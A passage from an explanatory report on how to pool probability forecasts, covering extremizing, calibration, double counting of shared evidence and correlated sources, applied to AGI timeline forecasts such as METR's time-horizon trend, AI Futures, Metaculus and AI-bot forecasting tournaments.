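| Pooling rule | Brier, weighted | Logarithmic, weighted | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
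| Geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the linear pool in every column, but weighting mattered more than the formula. With equal weights, switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds improved the Brier score by 0.008. Switching from equal weights to recency weights then improved it by another 0.014. Metaculus also had a proprietary forecast that gave more weight to people with good records. It scored 0.110 on the 722 questions for which it was available, but later began to underperform.

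In this test, the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities came first or tied for first in every column. This is surprising because the rule is incoherent. It doesn't rescale its results so that the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. For A, B and C, it would give AGI by the end of 2030 a 26.2% chance and, when applied to the "no" probabilities, give no AGI by then a 63.2% chance, leaving 10.6% unassigned. The rule did well because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the events they were asked about would happen, and leaving out the rescaling lowers every "yes" forecast. Its score became much worse when it was applied to the chance of "no" instead, while the other rules score the same either way. In a later rerun with newer questions, it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds, because its earlier advantage had come from correcting for a bias of that community at that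 time.

### Extremizing with and without hindsight

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score on Metaculus but made the logarithmic score clearly worse. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more than the Brier score does, and a factor of 2.5 turns a forecast of 90% into 99.6%. A factor of 1.5 did better and outperformed the other rules on recent questions.

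Some factor will nearly always look good in hindsight, though, because any pool that isn't perfectly calibrated can be improved this way. The Metaculus community also became less underconfident, going from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards by the platform's own measure. A factor that worked on the older questions could therefore be too strong for the newer ones.

A fairer test is to choose the extremizing factor using the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next one. Over about 200 questions, this rolling method scored slightly better than the median and the plain geometric mean of odds, but the three were almost indistinguishable on a chart. Extremizing therefore helped very little, even with a steady supply of resolved questions from the same forecasters.

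The same problem affects the case for log odds. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, so it could have scored better on Metaculus simply because the crowd was underconfident. An advocate of log odds tested this by extremizing both pools by every factor from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05. With the best factor for each, the two had the same Brier score, and log odds did better only on the logarithmic score. Both factors were chosen in hindsight, but the result suggests that much of the original advantage came from making the forecasts more extreme. On a later set of 330 questions, when the crowd was better calibrated, the Brier scores were closer: 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the linear pool.

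### Why one experiment found almost no difference

In 1978 David Seaver tested eleven groups of four people on 100 general-knowledge questions. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well.

The likely reason is that the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results, as they did for Samotsvety's forecasts. In a simulation with groups of ten forecasters, the pooled results typically differed by no more than three percentage points when most of the individual probabilities lay between 10% and 90%. When they ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach 18 points.

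These comparisons provide little evidence about very extreme forecasts. The Metaculus calculation used probabilities from 1% to 99%, and the superforecaster analysis replaced 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9%. So the good scores for log odds don't show that an analyst should let one source's 0.01% chance of AGI by 2030 outweigh the others.

### Dates, quantities and whole distributions

An AGI timeline is a distribution over dates, so forecasts of quantities are a closer comparison than yes-or-no questions, but the results for them are less clear. Quantile averaging has a mixed record against the linear pool, and fitted corrections don't transfer well. For example, applying Gneiting and Ranjan's correction for Seattle temperatures to stock returns would have made the pooled distribution too narrow.

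Economists have more experience combining single-number forecasts. Wang and colleagues describe a study of GDP growth and unemployment forecasts in which few methods beat the simple average. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third for yearly data, and a median of four simple methods came sixth for single-number forecasts overall. In theory, weights based on past accuracy should win with enough data, but in practice equal weights often do better, which statisticians call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Estimating the weights introduces errors, which can be larger than the improvement from better weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* similarly notes that linear pooling of probabilities often beats more sophisticated methods because they overfit.

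The recency weights on Metaculus don't contradict this. They follow a fixed formula that ignores each forecaster's past accuracy, so they don't have to be estimated from a small sample.

Wang and colleagues report that trimmed means do well when individual forecasts vary a lot, as do *winsorized* means, which replace the most extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones. Either would stop a respondent who expects AGI in 10,000 years from dominating an average of dates. But a test of single-number forecasts can't show whether a pooled distribution has the right width, and the linear pool and quantile averaging differ in the width they produce.

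### Pools of AI forecasters

Language models are useful for studying pooling because they can make many forecasts cheaply. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models from 2023 the same 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, and took the median. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of a crowd of 925 people, although a test of 31 questions could easily miss a modest difference.

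The models' average forecast was well above 50%, even though the questions resolved "yes" and "no" almost equally often. Adding more models with the same tendency wouldn't correct it. *Platt scaling*, a standard way to recalibrate forecasts, can:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=b+a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The values of a and b come from resolved questions. The factor a extremizes the forecasts, while the constant b shifts them all in the same direction, towards "yes" or towards "no", which ordinary extremizing around 50% can't do.

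Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. On bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 for yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 for multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant improvements. Recalibrating only one side can distort a comparison. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a forecasting system by Phan and colleagues scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 afterwards, while the human crowd, whose forecasts were not recalibrated, scored 0.0952. Recalibration therefore moved the system from behind the crowd to ahead of it. An informal attempt to replicate the result on different questions failed.

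Averaging several runs is now standard practice. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winning bot makers said they combined multiple forecasts. How the forecasts differ seems to matter too. One high-ranking bot included the model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models. Asking one model to answer as several personalities brought little or no improvement in two small Metaculus tests. The answers all came from the same model, so they drew on the same knowledge and probably shared many of the same errors.

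Some bot makers also guard against extreme errors by keeping their probabilities between a minimum and a maximum. About 38% of the winners did this, including 47% of the top 15 and 29% of the lower half. This is only a correlation in a small survey, but it is plausible that capping helps, because a bot that misreads a question and answers with near certainty can lose a whole season's gains, while a correct answer of 99.9% scores hardly more than one of 99%. The same reasoning supports a minimum probability for each source in a logarithmic pool, though the tournament results don't show how low to set it for AGI.

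Schoenegger and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved their accuracy by 17% to 28% when shown the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. This result covers only two models, but it is a reason to collect forecasts before the forecasters see one another's answers.

### What carries over to AGI

All this evidence comes from questions that resolve soon. The data in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), for example, cover 166 geopolitical events between September 2011 and May 2013. Over such short periods the status quo usually holds, as it did for 100 of the 123 events the superforecasters predicted. Extremizing a forecast already below 50% moves it towards "no", which is usually the right direction on questions like these. For AGI by 2060, the pool of A, B and C is well above 50%, so extremizing would move it towards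 100%. Tournaments made up mostly of events that never happened provide much less evidence for extremizing in that direction.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) finds that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. An AGI pool might contain a survey of 1,714 researchers, a Metaculus forecast and a superforecaster panel. Each has already averaged out much of its members' individual noise, so averaging the three removes less. The rest is mostly bias, such as the 17-year effect of the survey's question format, and real differences in information and theory. Pooling individuals has produced large gains, but pooling these sources would probably produce smaller ones.

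The most robust finding is that a simple pool with equal weights is hard to beat without a lot of relevant data. Averaging log odds did somewhat better than averaging probabilities in the geopolitical tournaments and on Metaculus, and about equally well on Seaver's questions. These results support averaging log odds as a default for a group of similar, careful forecasters answering a yes-or-no question. They are weaker evidence for using it to combine rival models of AI progress, or to pool overconfident forecasters, for whom a less extreme pool may be better.

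Extremizing factors, Platt scaling, track-record weights and beta transformations all depend on the forecasters' results on resolved questions. Anyone who applies settings from other questions to AGI has to assume that forecasts of a single event decades away have the same errors as forecasts of elections and troop withdrawals.

The question of whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030 will resolve only once, which won't provide enough data to choose between the rules. The linear pool of A, B and C gives 33.3%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 29.3%. If the right probability were 30%, their expected Brier scores would differ by about 0.001, and almost 5,000 resolved questions like this one would be needed for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the right probability were 20%, about 50 questions would be enough.

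Favouring newer forecasts is easier because it requires no fitted parameter. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, so an analyst has good reason to give their forecast less weight than an equally informed one from this autumn. The analyst has to judge how much less, because Metaculus designed its formula for a crowd that keeps updating its forecasts, not for surveys that appear every year or two.

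## What double counting is

*Double counting* means giving shared evidence more influence on the pooled forecast than it would have if the analyst counted it once. For example, if ten people revise their AGI forecasts in the same week, they may all have read the same essay, so their new forecasts aren't necessarily separate evidence.

### Three readers of one essay

Three new hypothetical sources each start with a 20% probability of AGI by some date, or odds of 0.25. All three read the same essay, whose evidence is three times as likely to turn up if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't. Following Bayes' rule, each source multiplies its odds by this factor of 3, the essay's *likelihood ratio*. The new odds are 0.75, so each source reports a probability of 42.9%.

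Averaging doesn't by itself inflate shared evidence. Averaging the three reports gives 42.9%, which is correct because they all rest on the same evidence. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply the starting odds by 3 once for each report, counting the same evidence three times, and get odds of 6.75, or a probability of 87.1%.

Now suppose each source also has a piece of private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, independent of the others' evidence. Each source's odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, so each reports 60%. Someone with all the evidence would count the essay once and each private piece once, which gives odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 6, or 85.7%.

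| | Essay only | Essay and private evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each source's report | 42.9% | 60% |
| Average of the reports | 42.9% | 60% |
| All updates multiplied as if independent | 87.1% | 98.2% |
| Right answer | 42.9% | 85.7% |

When forecasters have private evidence, averaging their log odds gives a probability that is too low, because the average includes the essay at full strength but each private piece at only a third of its strength. Multiplying gives a probability that is too high.

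Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives a formula that counts everything once. If o_i are the odds from source i and o_S are the odds that the shared information alone would justify, the combined odds are

$$o=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i}{o_S^{\,n-1}}.$$

In the example this is 1.5³ / 0.75², or 6. An earlier version, *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004), explains the division. Each of the n forecasts includes the shared information, so the analyst has to take it out n − 1 times. This is the same as the earlier formula for adding up separate evidence, except that it starts from the 42.9% the sources believed after reading the essay. An analyst who starts from the sources' original 20% gets 98.2%, because that removes the extra copies of the prior but still counts the essay three times.

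The analyst needs only each source's forecast and the forecast that the shared information would support, and doesn't have to see any source's private evidence.

The formula assumes that no smaller group within the pool shares evidence that the others lack. Suppose two of the three sources have seen the same leaked benchmark result, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and nobody has any other private evidence. Those two report 60% and the third reports 42.9%. The right answer is 60%, but the formula counts the leak twice and gives odds of 3, or 75%.

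### What averages leave out

Averages tend to give private evidence too little weight, which is called the *shared-information problem*. Palley and Soll (2019) analyse it in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, using a model that applies to tosses of a bent coin. Suppose three people watch the same 10 tosses, of which 3 land heads. Each then makes 10 more tosses in private and gets 7 heads. Each has now seen 10 heads in 20 tosses and, ignoring any prior beliefs, estimates a 50% chance of heads, so their average is also 50%. But the group has seen 24 heads in 40 different tosses, so the best estimate is 60%.

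In general, if m shared tosses have an average of s and each person's ℓ private tosses have an average of t_i, the best estimate and the average of the n individual estimates are

$$\frac{ms+\ell\sum_i t_i}{m+n\ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{ms+\ell\,\bar t}{m+\ell}.$$

The average gives the shared tosses half the weight, although they make up only a quarter of the data. With 100 people, they would make up 1% of the data and still get half the weight. As the crowd grows, the average therefore wastes a larger share of what its members know.

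A common prior also counts as shared information. When Palley and Soll ran an experiment with 72 coins, people's estimates tended to drift towards 50%. They suspect that some participants already believed coins are fair. If so, averaging would not have reduced the effect of that belief, however many participants there were.

Averages of company earnings forecasts have the same problem. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, showed that they give too much weight to what all the analysts know and too little to what each has found out. According to *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), voting similarly favours shallow information that everyone has over specialised knowledge that few people have, and adjusting for people's confidence doesn't reliably solve this. In a pool of AGI forecasts, an insider's knowledge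 is most at risk of getting too little weight, because the insider may be the only source who has it.

### Extremizing away from what everyone knows

Moving the average from 60% to 85.7% is a form of extremizing. If the analyst measures the average's distance in log odds from the shared belief of 42.9%, the right factor to multiply it by is 3, the number of sources with separate evidence. If the analyst measures the distance from 50% instead, the factor would have to be 4.42, which doesn't correspond to anything in the example.

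Extremizing away from 50% can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the essay has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the shared belief from 20% to 75%, and each source's private evidence halves the odds. Each source still reports 60%, but all the private evidence now points against AGI by that date, so the correct odds are 3/8, or 27.3%. Extremizing away from 50% would raise the forecast, whereas extremizing away from 75% by a factor of 3 gives 27.3%.

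Dietrich tabulates the combined probability for two people who share some information and also have independent private evidence. If both report 75%, the result depends on what probability the shared information alone would justify.

| Shared belief | Combined probability when both report 75% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

Because the reports are the same in every row, an analyst who has only the forecasts can't tell how far to extremize them, or even in which direction.

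### Multiplication and false confirmation

Multiplying overlapping evidence is the most damaging form of double counting because the error grows with every source. Counting ten readers of the original essay as separate sources would raise the 20% to 99.99%, even though the evidence is still only one essay.

Partial overlap can be nearly as bad. In the earlier rare-disease example, two positive tests justified a probability of 9% only because the tests were independent. Neyman points out that one test may be more likely to give a false positive if another already has. Suppose that each test is positive for 80% of sick people and 8% of healthy people, but that half of the healthy people with a false positive on the first test also get one on the second. The second positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, instead of 10, and the probability of disease is only 1.6%.

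Treating agreement between sources as confirmation is a different mistake, because it can make the analyst too confident in the pooled forecast without changing the forecast itself. Suppose each source's median arrival date has a shared error with a standard deviation of ten years and an individual error with a standard deviation of one year. The three medians will usually lie within a couple of years of one another. An analyst who estimated the uncertainty of their average from that spread would get a standard error of about 0.6 years, but the true figure is about ten years, because the spread reflects only the individual errors.

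*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared experts' judgements with known outcomes and found that agreement within a panel didn't predict how well it performed. That fits the example of the three sources who all reported 60%. They would also agree if none of them had private evidence, and 60% would then be the right forecast.

### Copies and deference

Averaging did no harm when everyone had read the same essay, because all the sources gave the same forecast. It does harm when some sources copy one another and others disagree. Suppose two more groups adopt A's forecast unchanged, and the ministry pools all five published forecasts with equal weights.

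| AGI by end 2030 | A, B and C | Three copies of A, with B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 44% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29.3% | 41% |
| Pointwise median | 30% | 60% |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | 27% |

The two copies of A add no new information, but they reduce the combined weight of B and C from two thirds to two fifths. The combined forecast moves towards A under every rule, and the linear pool's median moves from July 2036 to February 2033. The pointwise median moves furthest. It is robust to one extreme source, but A and its copies now make up three of the five sources. With quantile averaging, the shift is enough to make the ministry buy its safeguard.

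Deference has a similar effect but is harder to see, because the forecasts remain different. Suppose C's 10% is an *independent impression*, meaning what C would believe without deferring to anyone else's forecast. If C then moves halfway towards A's 60%, C reports 35%. The average of A and C rises from 35% to 47.5%, and A's original forecast has three quarters of the weight. If B also moves halfway towards A, to 45%, the linear pool of all three is 46.7%, higher than with the two copies.

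C may have been right to defer, because the 35% could well be a better forecast than the 10%. A reader who consults only C should prefer the 35%. All-things-considered forecasts suit such a reader because they include whatever the forecaster has learned from other people. For the same reason, they are the most likely to already reflect another source in the pool.

When sources share evidence, the right weights can be far from equal. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) gives the example of two investigators whose samples of 30 and 40 observations have 10 in common. The investigators can't remove the duplicates because nobody knows which observations overlap. The best estimate weights each sample's mean by the number of observations that only that investigator has, 20 and 30, which gives weights of 40% and 60%. By the same rule, if the second sample contained all 30 of the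 first investigator's observations, the first mean would get no weight. A forecast should likewise get no weight if another source in the pool has already taken all of its evidence properly into account.

When two forecasters defer to each other, their average may not change. If A and C each move halfway towards the other's original forecast, both report 35%, which was already their average. But their disagreement has disappeared, and an analyst may take the new agreement as confirmation. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes a 2011 paper by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, which similarly found that showing people others' predictions tended to narrow the range of predictions without making the average more accurate.

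### The equivalent number of independent sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every source's error has the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The error of the average of n sources then has variance

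$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

With independent sources, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent sources:

$$n_{\text{eq}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
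| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the errors of the 1,714 researchers in the AI Impacts survey had a correlation of only 0.2, their average would be worth slightly less than that of five independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.5, the second source adds one third of an independent source, the third adds a sixth and the fourth a tenth. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls the result surprising and says an extra correlated expert contributes "usually very little".

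The coin example shows where the limit comes from. Half of each person's 20 tosses are shared, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the three people count as 1.5 independent people. Their average is as reliable as an estimate from 30 tosses, although they have seen 40 different ones between them. The other ten are lost because averaging doesn't separate the shared tosses from the private ones. Zeckhauser's two investigators have 60 different observations, which count as 54.5 for the same reason. A crowd of thousands would see tens of thousands of tosses, but its average would never be more reliable than an estimate from 40, because the ten shared tosses would always have half the weight.

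The result depends on several assumptions, including that the errors have a joint normal distribution. Clemen and Winkler consider this a reasonable approximation in many cases, but it fits log odds better than arrival dates, whose distribution is lopsided and can include "never". The formula measures how reliable an average is, not how far to extremize it, although the same expression appeared earlier as the total weight in a model of extremizing.

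Equal correlations are the least realistic assumption for AGI forecasts. Suppose three sources have errors with a correlation of 0.9 and a fourth source's error is unrelated to theirs. The equal-weight average of all four is worth 1.70 independent sources. The best weights would raise this to 2.07, with the fourth source contributing 1 and the other three together contributing 1.07. One source that uses separate evidence can therefore be worth almost as much as three that share evidence. A result by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu discuss in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, similarly implies that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be better than adding the most accurate expert available.

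Experts' judgements are often highly correlated. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the errors of the 13 people at *Time* were as correlated as their forecasts, their forecasts together would be about as informative as those of 1.6 independent forecasters.

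But that probably exaggerates the problem. Good forecasters' answers rise and fall together partly because they all follow the truth, so the correlation between their errors can be much lower. For AGI, the analyst has to guess the correlation between errors.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Experts who have the same data, similar training or overlapping methods can make correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu treat all of these as sources of correlation, but the right correction differs, because evidence that experts share should still count once, while a mistake they share shouldn't count at all.

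Suppose the essay that all three sources read contained a calculation error, and its evidence was worth nothing. With each source's private evidence worth a ratio of 2, the sources would still report 60% and Dietrich's formula would still give 85.7%, but the right answer would be odds of 0.25 × 8 = 2, or 66.7%. Removing the surplus copies of the essay still leaves one copy with the error in it. Somebody would have to check the calculation, because adding more sources who had read the essay and missed the error wouldn't help.

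Shared methods can do more harm because they affect how people read their private evidence. Suppose all three sources give too much weight to a certain kind of benchmark result. Each has a different result and assigns it a ratio of 2, but the correct ratio is 1.2. If the essay is sound, the right answer is 56.4%. The plain average of 60% is close, but counting every private piece in full gives 85.7% because the same exaggeration enters the calculation three times. The better the analyst corrects for shared information, the more the correction amplifies this kind of mistake.

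People can also read the same essay differently without having private evidence. If three sources assign it likelihood ratios of 9, 3 and 1, they will report 69.2%, 42.9% and 20%. Multiplying the ratios would give 87.1%, but that would treat three opinions about one text as separate evidence. Dietrich regards linear and geometric pooling as more suitable for such disagreements. Here the linear pool gives 44% and the geometric mean of odds gives 42.9%. Dietrich and List likewise base the choice between averaging probabilities geometrically and multiplying them on whether the opinions rest on shared or private information.

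The correlation between forecasts won't reliably distinguish these cases. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two judges who use exactly the same evidence in the same way have a correlation of only 0.5 if each adds random noise as variable as the evidence itself. Neither has private evidence, so the analyst should average out the noise without extremizing. Two judges who each follow a different indicator will have highly correlated forecasts if the indicators tend to rise together. Low correlation may therefore reflect noise rather than private evidence, and forecasters who use different sources can still duplicate each other's evidence.

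## Shared inputs behind current AGI forecasts

An analyst has to identify the evidence that sources share before adjusting for it. Forecasters who publish their reasoning usually name their evidence, so some of the overlap can be found in what they publish. In 2026, the most prominent shared input is a single series of measurements.

### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long human professionals need for them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may have grown faster since.

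The AI Futures Project relies heavily on these figures. The original version of its model used them to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, as Lifland and colleagues explain, and the August 2026 version added other methods. In April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates, the first four reasons they gave all concerned the time horizon, which they consider the best single piece of evidence about coding automation.

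Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) extrapolates the same kind of trend, with task lengths doubling about every four months, and cites METR's measurement of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute based survey questions on METR's measurements. Its panelists forecast how the *80% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, would grow from the 1.5 hours measured when the survey opened.

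The AI Futures Model, which uses METR's data, is also the basis for a timelines model published by a METR researcher. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the researcher's model as "a simplified version of the AI Futures Model". The researcher is Thomas Kwa, according to METR's list of notes, and he is also the first author of the paper that introduced the time horizon. Pooling his forecast with those of AI Futures would mean combining forecasts from two versions of the same model.

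| Forecast | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | METR horizons, doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Kwa, February 2026 | A simplified AI Futures Model with eight parameters | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Task lengths doubling about every four months | Tasks that take a person weeks could come within reach in 2027 |
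| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | METR's 80% horizon | Eight-hour tasks by 2030 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | METR's 80% horizon | Eight-hour tasks by 2028 |

Forecasters who rely on the same measurement share its errors. Suppose that automating a profession takes a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from eight hours, that is about eight doublings, which would take 32 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 56 months if it doubles every seven. If something about METR's tasks made a seven-month doubling time look like four months, everyone who extrapolated this way would predict automation two years too early. An error in the length of the horizons would matter less. If the true horizons were only a quarter of the measured ones, automation would take two more doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate.

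Forecasts that extend the trend to month-long projects deserve the most caution because they extrapolate far beyond the tasks behind the original calculation. According to METR's progress report, those tasks mostly took people eight hours or less.

Anthropic's forecast also draws on evidence that outsiders don't have. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An analyst who dropped Anthropic's forecast because it uses METR's trend would also lose this evidence.

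Older forecasts share fewer inputs. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its writers had formed their views on timelines and mostly finished the text before METR published its graph. An overlap found in 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily extend to the same people's earlier forecasts.

### One model under several names

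Sarma and colleagues call Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors the most influential compute-based model for forecasting AGI. Epoch AI's review counts it as a model, with a weight of 0.50, and counts Cotra's personal forecast as a judgement, with a weight of 0.17. Epoch AI notes that she derived her personal forecast from the same model, after lowering the bar for what counts as transformative AI and becoming more confident that scaling up current methods would be enough. Holden Karnofsky's forecast, with a weight of 0.12, also draws on several of the models in the review.

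Epoch AI pooled models and judgements separately, so neither pool contains Cotra twice. But averaging the two pools would give Cotra's model and her own forecast from it a combined third of the weight. With Karnofsky's forecast included, about 40% of the weight would rest at least partly on biological anchors.

A less obvious case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and related questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was 20.5%. Hadshar, writing with the institute, also reports that Cotra's model gives about 20% by 2050 when some of the superforecasters' other answers are used as inputs. The same group supplied the first figure and some of the inputs behind the second,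 so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

The table that compares these results with other published forecasts has at least five entries from Cotra, three from Samotsvety and two from Metaculus. Repeated entries do no harm in a comparison, but in a pool each one would give its source more weight without adding a forecaster. Dashboards that average several questions from one platform have the same problem. Metaculus has separate questions about weak and strong AGI, and many of the same people probably answer both.

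### Essays and people

The influence of essays is harder to trace. For the view that scaling up current methods will lead to AGI soon, Sarma and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These citations show which texts have come to represent the view, but not whether the texts changed anyone's forecast.

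In the one documented use of *AI 2027* as evidence, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the scenario with later events and concluded that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028 if events keep moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They also give a little weight to predictions by researchers they respect at AI companies, who keep expecting automated AI research even sooner than they do. Pooling insiders' forecasts with those of AI Futures would therefore count a little of the insiders' opinion twice.

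Some people also belong to more than one source. Lifland is one of the leaders of Samotsvety, according to 80,000 Hours, and now forecasts for AI Futures. If he was one of the eight Samotsvety forecasters of January 2023, giving that group and the three AI Futures forecasters equal weight as groups would give him 23% of the total. His old and new answers would both count, although he has presumably abandoned the old one. Lifland also produced the coding forecast behind *AI 2027* with Nikola Jurkovic and the company FutureSearch (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025, *Timelines Forecast*), and Jurkovic has since written up time horizon measurements for METR.

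The organisations also work together. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. None of this is improper, and it is hard to avoid in a field this small. Knowing another forecaster is also weaker evidence of overlap than using their data.

### What forecasters cite in their rationales

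Written rationales are the closest thing to a record of what a forecaster relied on. In the 2022 tournament, each team summarised its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes many of these summaries.

In its summary for the Bostrom question, one team cited Cotra's updated timelines, Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky. These are four of the five judgement-based sources in Epoch AI's review, so pooling the team's forecast with the review would count them twice. On another question, the same team recommended deferring somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus, reasoning that they had thought about the problem or had a good record.

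The summary also shows how a forecaster who adjusts for several sources in turn can count much the same evidence repeatedly. The team was impressed by recent AI models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. It also noted that Metaculus forecasts had moved to earlier dates, which it attributed to the same models. And it praised Karnofsky's numbers as thoughtful because he had used several approaches, including biological anchors and expert surveys.

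Other teams were suspicious of the same sources. One cited an argument that Metaculus forecasts are too optimistic about technology, another wanted to take AI experts' predictions "with a grain of salt", and a third pointed out that some of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had failed. Even the team that recommended deference thought Metaculus forecasts underestimated how hard it would be to build one system that can do several different tasks.

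The final forecasts don't look like copies either. At the end of October 2022, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was 2040. The superforecasters' median for an advanced AI system was 2060, even though the team that favoured deference considered such a system an easier target than strong AGI. The superforecasters had evidently read the Metaculus forecast but not adopted it. A citation therefore shows that a forecaster knew about a source, but the forecaster may have given it a lot of weight, a little, or even negative weight if they thought it was biased.

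Far more material is available for more recent forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of rationales from LEAP, the institute's current panel. The aim was to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts, not to count how often panelists relied on METR, Metaculus or one another.

### When forecasts moved together

Forecasts may rise and fall together because forecasters are reacting to the same news or copying one another, or because the group of people making the forecasts is changing. Each of the last few waves of revisions seems to have had a different mix of causes.

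The timelines of AI researchers, Metaculus and Samotsvety all became shorter around 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and 80,000 Hours concludes that its success surprised the researchers as much as everyone else. Copying is unlikely to explain the shift in the AI Impacts survey, because respondents answered separately and still gave later dates than Metaculus. But the survey's sample grew from 738 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, so new respondents may account for some of the 13-year change in the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI attributes much of Samotsvety's revision to a change in method, away from historical base rates and towards models of current AI progress.

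Changes in who is forecasting matter even more for Metaculus. The AGI question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and almost 2,000 responses by February 2026, so more than four fifths of the participants joined in between. In the extreme case where the original forecasters all stuck to 2040 and the newcomers all said 2033, the median would have moved by seven years without anyone changing their mind. Many of the original forecasters probably did revise their dates, but how many can't be determined from the published median.

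Several forecasts moved later in 2025. The Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both slipped by two years in the year to February 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, after reconsidering how fast time horizons were likely to grow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its median for full coding automation later by roughly three to five years. It attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence. Someone who saw only the dates might mistake these revisions for a shared response to disappointing models, or for imitation.

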